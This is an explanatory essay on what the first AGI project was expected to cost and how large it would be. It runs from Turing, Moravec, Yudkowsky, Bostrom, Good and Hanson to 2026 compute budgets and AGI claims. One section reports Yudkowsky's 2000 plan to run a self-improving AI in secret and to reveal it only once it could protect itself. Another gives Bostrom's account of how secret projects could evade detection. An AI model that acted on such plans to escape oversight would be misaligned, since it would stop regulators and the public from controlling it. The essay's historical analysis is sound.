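# The cost and scale of the first AGI project: early expectations and the billion-dollar frontier

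## What an AI project pays for, and how its size is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. People still disagree about whether one exists, but they have guessed for decades what the first would cost and who would build it. Many early writers pictured a handful of programmers using a machine they owned or rented, with a budget of a few million dollars at most. The companies that have come closest employ thousands of people, spend billions of dollars a year on computing and fill data centers the size of a town. Comparing the early expectations with these projects fairly requires knowing what the money buys and what would count as AGI.

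### Training, inference and the units

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on many numbers called weights. To train a model, the developer starts with weights that produce nonsense, has the program predict the next fragment of some text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode a good deal about grammar and the world. In later stages, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to get an answer is called inference. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference each time the model produces an answer.

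Both kinds of work use compute, a term for both the calculations and the hardware that performs them. Compute is the biggest expense for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) lists its components as specialized chips, data centers and power. The same chips can often train a model one week and serve customers the next. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it is divided, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so even a reader of the company's accounts has to estimate the cost of training alone.

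The unit of arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. People mix up the two terms because they look nearly alike in print.

Electrical power is also a rate. A megawatt is a million watts, enough to run about 500 electric kettles at once. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model, needed 35 megawatts.

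### Four answers to "what did it cost?"

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 chips. The laboratory and all its prices are invented, but the method is the one analysts use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn FLOP into dollars like this:

cost = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

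Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the peak speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of the Nvidia chip in Denain and Wu's calculation, and utilization is 30%. Each chip then does about 1.08 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and the run takes 50 million chip-hours. With 20,000 chips, it finishes in 2,500 hours, or about fifteen weeks.

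At a cloud-rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $125 million. This cost is easy to calculate because the rent already includes electricity and networking.

If the laboratory owns the machines, it pays less. Say the cluster cost $800 million, or $40,000 per chip including servers and cabling, and will last four years. The run uses about 7% of that life, or $57 million of the purchase price. Electricity for 28 megawatts over 2,500 hours, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, adds $7 million. The total, $64 million, is the amortized cost of the final training run, the run that produces the model people use. Cottier and colleagues calculated both the rental and amortized costs for a large set of real models. They found that the rental cost was about twice the amortized cost on average, and warn that the rental cost overstates what developers who own their hardware pay.

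Neither figure includes the work that came before. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu put final runs at only 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Let the share here be an eighth. All development compute then comes to $1 billion at rental rates, and $500 million in salaries and stock for the researchers brings the bill to $1.5 billion. (The laboratory would need other machines as well: that much computing would keep its 20,000 chips busy for more than two years.)

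| What the figure counts | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy, final run only | $64 million |
| The same run at cloud-rental rates | $125 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $800 million |
| All development compute at rental rates, plus staff | $1.5 billion |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest for the same model. Someone who knows the recipe could repeat the run for the first figure if they already own such a cluster, or for the second if they rent. The fourth is closest to the cost of being first, because a laboratory finds the recipe through experiments. The $800 million is what the laboratory has to raise from investors before it can start, though it will still have the cluster when the run is over.

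Even a single row of the table is uncertain. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for the main part of training and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00. Moving from 35% utilization at $1.50 to 15% at $3.00 raises the rental figure almost fivefold, to $300 million, for the same model.

Spending commitments are even harder to measure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives two totals for Anthropic. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, while MarketWatch reached a figure of up to $807 billion by adding up arrangements with different terms. The public filing redacts the total.

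### Money, chips, power, people and sites

A project can be large by one measure and small by another, as electricity shows most clearly. In the handful of models whose development costs Cottier and colleagues broke down, energy made up 2–6% of the cost, hardware 47–67% and research staff 29–49%. A forecaster who called electricity a trivial expense would have been right, but would have misled anyone who had to find a site with 35 megawatts to spare.

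Chip counts are comparable only within one generation and make, since a newer chip may do several times the work of an older one. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but, Tom's Hardware notes, does not give the percentage for each, so a total chip count would be a poor measure of its computing capacity. Spending is also an imprecise measure of computation. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar of research compute tends to buy fewer FLOP.

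Headcount and the number of sites vary even more freely. MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud providers, so a count of owned data centers would put the size of its research effort at zero. When an old prediction describes "a small team on rented machines", it makes separate claims about headcount and hardware ownership, and it usually implies a small budget as well. A company like MiniMax is evidence for the claim about renting, but not for the small budget.

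### Whether AGI already exists

Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud that hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently suggested the term to a group of researchers as the title for a book about machines with general abilities. According to Huxiu, OpenAI now defines AGI by economic value, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic by the acceleration of research, and François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzle tests, by how efficiently a system learns, so a model can meet one definition and fail another.

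OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), who relays the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that the word has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Both men have a commercial interest in these claims, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips, and that is a reason to want a named test.

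The best independent evidence came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, gives the player unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, which lets every model keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic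 of the field's claims, agreed, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

ARC Prize's definition requires a system to be able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and whether a system meets it can depend on how efficiency is measured. Measured in moves, Astra passes on these games, since with the second harness it needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels. The comparison is quite different in money or energy. The two headline runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, while human players received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a working brain, at 20 watts, costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

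OpenAI's own economic standard went largely unexamined. In late October, an EconoTimes (2026) article on Astra's two ARC scores noted that OpenAI had reported no result for the model on GDPval, the company's test of professional work. In November, OpenAI published a gain of 6.2 percentage points for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a successor test. Outsiders cannot check that gain because the test is internal, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains.

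Part of the confusion comes from conflating generality, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, with level, which is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Musser draws this distinction in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, and it helps clarify the claims made in late 2026, which mostly concern level. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepted that the model was intelligent but complained that it struggles to work out what its user wants.

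On 20 November an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. By 27 November an MIT specialist had successfully completed a series of technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not yet recognized one, according to Inc. Russia. After the announcement, Elon Musk made the grandest claim, that superintelligence, a level far above the human one, had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most seventeen-year-olds learn in 20 hours, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between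 Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. His objection counts against Musk's claim if the definition covers every human skill, but has much less force if it covers only intellectual work.

Several people close to the field still speak of AGI, or something like it, as yet to come. Inc. Russia reports that in November Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which suggests he doesn't think it has arrived. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. This is also a forecast, and Altman has a commercial interest in it. Some forecasters now prefer narrower milestones, such as a system that can fully automate AI research or one that can do every digital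 task. thezvi uses both in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, arguing that people who talk about timelines often have different events in mind.

The cost of the first AGI project also depends on how AGI is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, a view he and Peter Norvig published in 2023. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that rate has held, dating the first AGI to 2023 rather than 2026 lowers the cost of its final training run by a factor of about fourteen. By contrast, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. He said it would be much more compact than a human being and would have read far less, but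 would still learn and reason better. If Bach is right, the first AGI project may not have happened yet, and the billions spent so far are a poor guide to what it will cost.

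## What early writers expected the first AGI project to look like

Predictions about the first AGI project are older than the term AGI, and most of them describe only part of the project. Some writers estimated the number of programmers, others estimated the price of a computer, and few mentioned secrecy. Eliezer Yudkowsky published a plan in 2000 that was unusual because it covered all three, although he soon changed his mind about who would do the work.

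### Turing's programmers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked what a computer would need in order to do well at the imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Doing well at this game is a narrower goal than AGI as now defined, but Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field.

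Turing thought the hardware was nearly good enough. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he favored the lower ones. He guessed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of this, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind man. That is about 125 megabytes, or half the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his figures. A store of 10⁷ bits was already feasible in 1950. He saw little need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

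Turing expected most of the labor to go into writing the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He did not show his calculation, but a program of 10⁹ digits would take a million working days at his pace, and sixty people would work about that many days in fifty years if each took a month off every year.

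Turing gave the figure of three thousand person-years mainly to show why he wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the first program short. Teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The experimenters would also have to try a series of child machines, keep the designs that learned well and work out why the others didn't. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He gave no headcount or budget for this plan. If it worked as he hoped, a few experimenters could presumably have replaced most of the sixty programmers.

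Five years later John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. They allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they had. This suggests they didn't expect hardware to hold the field back much. They asked for ten people for two months, and promised a significant advance on one or more parts of the problem rather than a complete thinking machine. Later in life, McCarthy went further. He wrote in a set of answers for general readers that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

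### Moravec's computer

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the hardware instead. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike computer would need to run at 10 teraops, or ten trillion operations a second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, quotes the sentence in the comments on Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. For the price to fall ten-thousandfold in about twenty years, the cost of a given amount of computing would have to halve roughly every eighteen months.

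Moravec's readers disagree about what he was predicting. In the same comments, Christiano objected to Yudkowsky's use of the sentence as a failed forecast of AGI. He read the surrounding text as placing the transformative effects of AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Other commenters cited a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" as a forecast of human-level machines by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, skimmed the book and found a prediction of human-equivalent computing power on a personal computer in forty years, and a looser one that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that Moravec treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite for serious research. Yudkowsky replied elsewhere in the thread that Moravec may have changed his argument between the 1988 version and a second one in 1998.

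The safest way to judge cost is to read Moravec's $10 million narrowly, as the purchase price of a machine fast enough to run a humanlike mind. It did not include the cost of paying people to write the program or of failed attempts. Moravec also did not commit himself to a small team, although almost any programmer who wanted to try could have afforded the hardware at $1,000.

### The Plan to Singularity

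Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI, first tried to build it quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a route to the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human. He announced a target date of 2010 in *SITE* (2000), sent to a mailing list on 1 January. The date was a deadline and only loosely a forecast. He feared that nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, would soon lead to a war that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to arrive first.

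Yudkowsky's method was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, becoming better at it each time. In the first version of the plan, he did not believe that one organization could build it. He expected that a group working alone would spend all its resources writing and debugging a few simple algorithms and some crude tools. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with "a realistic level of funding". He thought the founders of AI had planned small projects because their computers were so weak, and had then adopted theories of the mind that promised success on that scale.

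Yudkowsky therefore wanted to start an industry. Paid developers and volunteers would first write a programming language called Flare and a general framework for AI programs called Aicore, and release both as open-source software that anyone could use and alter. Companies would adopt the tools because they made ordinary software cheaper to write and fix. He put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would attract business. The users would then improve the tools and contribute new parts, as users of the Linux operating system had done. Yudkowsky compared this to the World Wide Web, where a few people designed the core and millions supplied the content.

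A dedicated team would come in only at the last stage, to turn the best version of Aicore into a seed AI, which he called Elisson. He expected this stage to need "an immense amount of ultra-top-flight brainpower" and possibly a centralized effort. He hoped that by then each small improvement from the research would earn money in the existing industry, giving somebody a reason to pay for it. He guessed that the software would not have a substantial user base for four years, and that the rest might take another six.

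### Staff and money in the plan

A nonprofit organization, the Singularity Institute, would run the core of this effort. Yudkowsky expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers and to grow to "a couple of dozen people" after it found a major sponsor or won grants. That number included a few researchers and some staff for public relations. He matched stages of growth to levels of funding:

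| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to support |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a nonprofit that could apply for grants |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Full-time development teams, professional writers and central offices, with perhaps a minimal version of the final project |
| About $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Rapid development, research in cognitive science and large-scale publicity, with possibly a supercomputer of its own |

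He called these figures guesses "even with respect to the order of magnitude". His one benchmark was the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit that spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff members in 1999. Since the $404,000 was one year's spending, he probably meant the lower rows of the table as annual budgets too.

These passages support quite different predictions. At the top level of funding, Yudkowsky thought the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". But he wrote that a couple of dozen people could probably get there without moving to a higher level of funding, given unlimited time. The extra hundreds of millions were meant to speed up the work, because he had a deadline. At least in the first version of the plan, the staff would also have been a small part of the workforce, since most of the labor would come from volunteers and other companies.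 He turned down venture capital partly for this reason. An investor would probably insist on keeping the design private, and Yudkowsky preferred one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers to ten full-time developers.

Yudkowsky's section on getting started gives much smaller sums. He knew of at least three potential part-time volunteers, so work could begin slowly with no money. With around $30,000, the project could launch in the hope of attracting more. His best guess for a proper start was $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. This would support one developer working on Flare and Yudkowsky working on Aicore. Setting up the nonprofit would cost about $10,000 in legal fees.

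These figures, which most resemble the popular picture of two programmers and a small grant, are a budget for the first few years of a ten-year plan. Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity was "not something that's likely to happen with only two full-time programmers", and that a volunteer operation was even less likely to bring it about. He wanted the start-up money to help the institute attract larger sums later, mainly from wealthy people in Silicon Valley.

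### Renting a supercomputer quietly

The plan has a separate estimate for hardware. At some point, Yudkowsky supposed, Elisson would begin to make creative changes to its own design and then run up against the limits of the computers in the office. The institute would need a machine large enough for it to continue. He considered three cases:

- The institute already has adequate hardware in its basement, and the problem does not arise.
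- Adequate hardware exists elsewhere, and the institute rents it "for a few days and a couple of million bucks".
- No adequate hardware exists yet. The institute tries the best machine available, fails, and goes on with its research until a significantly better one appears.

He thought a few days would be enough because he expected a program near human intelligence to improve its own design very quickly and surpass the human level. The couple of million dollars would pay for one final run, after years of development on ordinary machines. He did not estimate how much computation the run would require, so the figure reflects the price of renting a supercomputer more than any calculation of how much computation a mind needs.

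The low price also depended on other people's investment. Yudkowsky wanted to encourage software that used massive amounts of computing power, so that companies would have reason to build very large machines and rent them out. He worried that demand for faster computers might weaken and leave manufacturers without the money for new chip factories. He also suggested designing a "brute force" seed AI in advance, as an emergency measure in case nanotechnology came first. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, on computers that nobody could yet build.

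Yudkowsky planned to make Aicore and Flare public from the beginning, with their code on the web and paid staff to promote them, but to keep the final run private. He dropped an earlier idea of spreading the run over computers across the internet because such a visible event would invite protest and regulation. Renting a supercomputer would attract less attention, provided that its owners either believed in the project or turned "a blind eye". After the run succeeded, the AI would design nanotechnology in a small laboratory that the institute had equipped beforehand, possibly with little more than a special microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The public would learn of the AI once it could already protect itself. If governments tried to ban the research earlier, he was prepared to move it abroad or have the volunteers work anonymously.

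### From an industry to a private team

After Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note to the top of the plan, withdrawing much of it. He now thought that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary. The institute was not then planning to use open-source development, and a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected. He must have written the note by late April 2001, when he last modified the page.

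This version is closest to the small-team picture and has the fewest numbers, with no new headcount or budget. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes an early statement from the institute that put the arrival of a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute called this a guess that depended heavily on funding.

Yudkowsky still thought that minds were complex. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argued that intelligence is a collection of many specialized, interdependent systems, and that AI researchers had failed because they looked for a single principle behind it. He wrote that even a primitive general intelligence might require "a tremendous amount of functional complexity", and advised researchers to assume that the problem is always harder than it looks, even after they have allowed for this.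 In 2000 he had used much the same complexity as an argument for recruiting an entire industry. He had since changed his estimate of how much of it people would have to build before the program could help.

### Bostrom on size and detection

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the size of the first successful project would depend on the route it took. Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a copy of it as software, would require many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment, so a large, well-funded project would probably achieve it first. He found AI harder to predict. It might take a very large research program or a small group, and he did not rule out a lone hacker.

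He did say that a large project would have the advantage if the system had many parts that people had to tune to one another and then fill with knowledge by hand. If the seed AI was a simple system that depended on getting a few basic principles right, a small team or an individual might build it. A small group would also have a better chance if most of the earlier progress had appeared in published papers or open-source software, because it could then supply the last missing idea without having developed the rest. Unlike Yudkowsky's note, this is a conditional prediction, and it allows for a small final team that relies on decades of work by a worldwide scientific community.

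Bostrom expected that once governments believed in such a project, they would probably nationalize it if it was on their own territory and might steal or sabotage it if it was abroad. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects, and he supposed they would look harder when prestigious scientists began to say that superintelligence was close.

An agency could fairly easily watch the few best-funded groups, but preventing all unauthorized work would require much wider surveillance. It could identify emulation projects by their equipment. AI research, Bostrom wrote, needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory needed only pen and paper, so an agency would have to watch people instead. Most capable researchers leave a trail of papers, conference talks and forum posts. But a project intended to be secret from the outset could pose as an ordinary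 software company, and only experts who studied its code closely would discover what it was doing. Bostrom's pessimism about detection rested on a view of the hardware needed that was much like McCarthy's, at least for the research stage.

### Writers who expected a large effort

The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, had always expected the first machine to be expensive. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that it would arrive in 1978, at a price he called high but "cheap at the price". He judged the scale of the task by the number of brain cells, whereas Turing had used digits of program. The human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches for receiving signals, or a trillion branches in all. A machine with close to that many parts would be a huge engineering project. Good added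 that he might have overestimated the cost, because future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. He expected people to then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor.

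He seems to have imagined that nations would build the first machines. He suggested that if the first two appeared in America and Russia, they would decide to link themselves into one. He thought that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. This scenario leaves little room for a private team or for secrecy.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) still expected the cost to be very large, and therefore thought it worth considering the machine's value. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better ones, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make" (reproduced by organism.earth). He again cited the million-fold advantage in speed, but thought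 it fairly probable that the machine would still have to be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once. This reduces the saving he had hoped for in 1962, when he thought speed might make up for having fewer parts.

In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson used the history of technology to question how much a single firm could gain from a set of tools that improve one another. He asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a business plan from such a firm, called UberTool. Hanson agreed that this kind of mutual improvement happens and contributes to growth, but he argued that an especially favorable burst of it usually runs out quickly. He counted no more than three bursts in all of human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His argument bears on Yudkowsky's private team, although he was not estimating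 the budget of an AGI project. That team could stay small only if the seed AI kept improving itself long after its designers had run out of ideas.

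## Why a small team seemed enough

Yudkowsky's private research team rested on an argument that he and others made piece by piece over many years. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Insight limits intelligence more than computing power does. Hardware gets cheaper while the insight is missing, so the machine will cost little by the time somebody has it.
2. The design of a mind is compact. The design of the human brain fits in the genome, so a few people could write something of that size.
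3. A program that improves itself does work for which a project would otherwise need staff and money.
4. The project can keep these gains to itself, so richer rivals do not catch up.

In this argument, cheap hardware and a short design let a few people start. The AI's self-improvement lets them finish without hiring, and working in private keeps a larger group from overtaking them. If any of these premises is false, the team needs more money at some stage, or someone with more money builds AGI first.

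*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the most detailed test of this argument, a series of posts from late 2008 on the blog the two shared. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI very rapidly making itself far more intelligent than anything else around. He asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could do this while human society carried on at its usual pace. He noted that most critics doubted the speed, but Hanson doubted that one project could do it alone, so their debate was largely about the size of the project.

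### Premise 1: insight is scarcer than computing power

In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that computers were already fast enough to think, but that nobody knew how to make them do it. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran at two billion cycles a second. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) suspected that the brain runs so many neurons at once mostly to make up for their slowness. He thought that with the right program, a midsize cluster could outpace a person even with less total computing power than a brain. One reader objected that the parallel work is real computation, on the order of 10¹⁵ operations a second or more. Only the fastest supercomputers of 2008 could match that, so if the reader was right, sufficient hardware had only just become available and was still expensive.

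The record of forecasts gave Yudkowsky some support. The best supercomputer of 2008 was about a hundred times faster than Moravec had thought necessary for a humanlike machine, yet none had appeared.

Yudkowsky criticized people who hoped to make up for missing insight with money. An acquaintance insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars, and Yudkowsky called this sum the "big rock" the man imagined hitting the problem with. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorized recipes and found the work hard because they didn't understand chemistry.

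Hanson answered that some systems are a mass of details, and that mastering them means mastering the details. He also asked how many insights the plan required. Twenty insights, each doubling the system's effectiveness and helping the team just enough to find the next, would produce about a millionfold gain, which Hanson considered nowhere near enough. He had spent nine years in AI research and had mostly seen people rearrange a few old ideas. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether a group of a given size can find them in reasonable time. It is, but the distinction does not much help the case for a small team, since a whole field might need decades to find even a simple principle.

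### What scaling laws did to the first premise

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, the average error in predicting the next fragment of text. As they increased the compute, along with the size of the model and the amount of text, the loss fell along a smooth curve called a power law:

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^α

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. They found that α was about 0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Suppose that a run costing $1 million reaches a loss of 3.00, and that cost rises in proportion to compute:

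| Cost of the run | Loss | Gain over the run above |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.00 | |
| $10 million | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| $100 million | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| $1 billion | 2.12 | 0.26 |

The gains shrink slowly while the extra cost goes from $9 million to $90 million to $900 million. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. (If each of Hanson's twenty insights let a system do the same work with half the compute, all of them together would be worth that one halving.)

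Companies spent more despite these diminishing returns, partly because small reductions in loss brought abilities that people would pay for, and partly because the curve made progress predictable. A company could fit the curve to a series of cheap runs, estimate what an expensive run would achieve, and show the estimate to investors. It couldn't make such an estimate for an insight that nobody had had yet. As long as the curve holds, spending more brings more progress, and the project with the most money leads.

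Insight still matters, because a better method can improve results at every level of compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their new model beat one four times its size trained with the same compute. But DeepMind published the finding, and a discovery of this kind is most useful to whoever has the most compute.

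In 2008 Yudkowsky allowed for diminishing returns from hardware, guessing that a moderately sophisticated AI might improve itself ten times as fast with 10,000 times as much computing power, a power law with an exponent of a quarter. He expected better software to do much more. In the debate he listed five plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to estimate how many operations the brain performs, raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer to match, and run the best available neural networks on it. He conceded that two others, copying the brain and rerunning evolution, would eventually work with enough resources. He did not concede this for the neural network plan, which is the closest of the five to what the leading companies later did.

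This weakens the premise as a forecast of how people would first get this far. It doesn't refute the underlying claim about intelligence, because a curve fitted to one family of methods gives no information about untried methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, still defends a version of the premise on these grounds.

### Premise 2: the design is compact

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it can be stored in two bits, and the whole genome takes up less than 800 megabytes. Only part of it concerns the brain. If the genome holds the design that a brain starts with, before it learns anything, that design fits within the same 800 megabytes. Turing's hope for a short program that could learn like a child looks reasonable by this measure.

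Yudkowsky's evidence was a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees share 95% of our DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same gross anatomy at about a quarter of the volume, yet only humans build computers. This suggested to him that a few late changes to a design can make an enormous difference. In *Hard Takeoff* he said the comparison suggested this only lightly, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for a lot of complex change to accumulate.

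A reader of that post agreed that the code of a working AI would probably be small, but thought this would help less than Yudkowsky hoped. The reader argued that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of connection strengths that the code had learned. The AI might improve its short program, though human programmers would already have done most of that. It still would not understand the learned part well enough to redesign it.

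Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the same division in other terms. Hanson called a system's few most important features its architecture and its many small, separable parts its content, and he thought content mattered more. His example was Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer one fact at a time. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had made. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture was overrated and that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible. He later compared minds to cities. Nobody expects to discover a grand theory of cities, which work well because people have got many details right.

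Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, while Cyc would be left with little more than simple mathematics. He wrote that people can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but they can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, and a chimpanzee's architecture is far more sophisticated than Cyc's.

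Then he asked Hanson about babies, who seem to do well on raw data. Hanson said that genes tell a baby which patterns to look for, and that adults direct its attention and tell it things. An AI would likewise have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. Nobody typed in the knowledge of today's language models, and the program that trains them is short, as Yudkowsky would have expected. The models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected, and storing what they learn takes far more space than a genome. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times the size of the genome.

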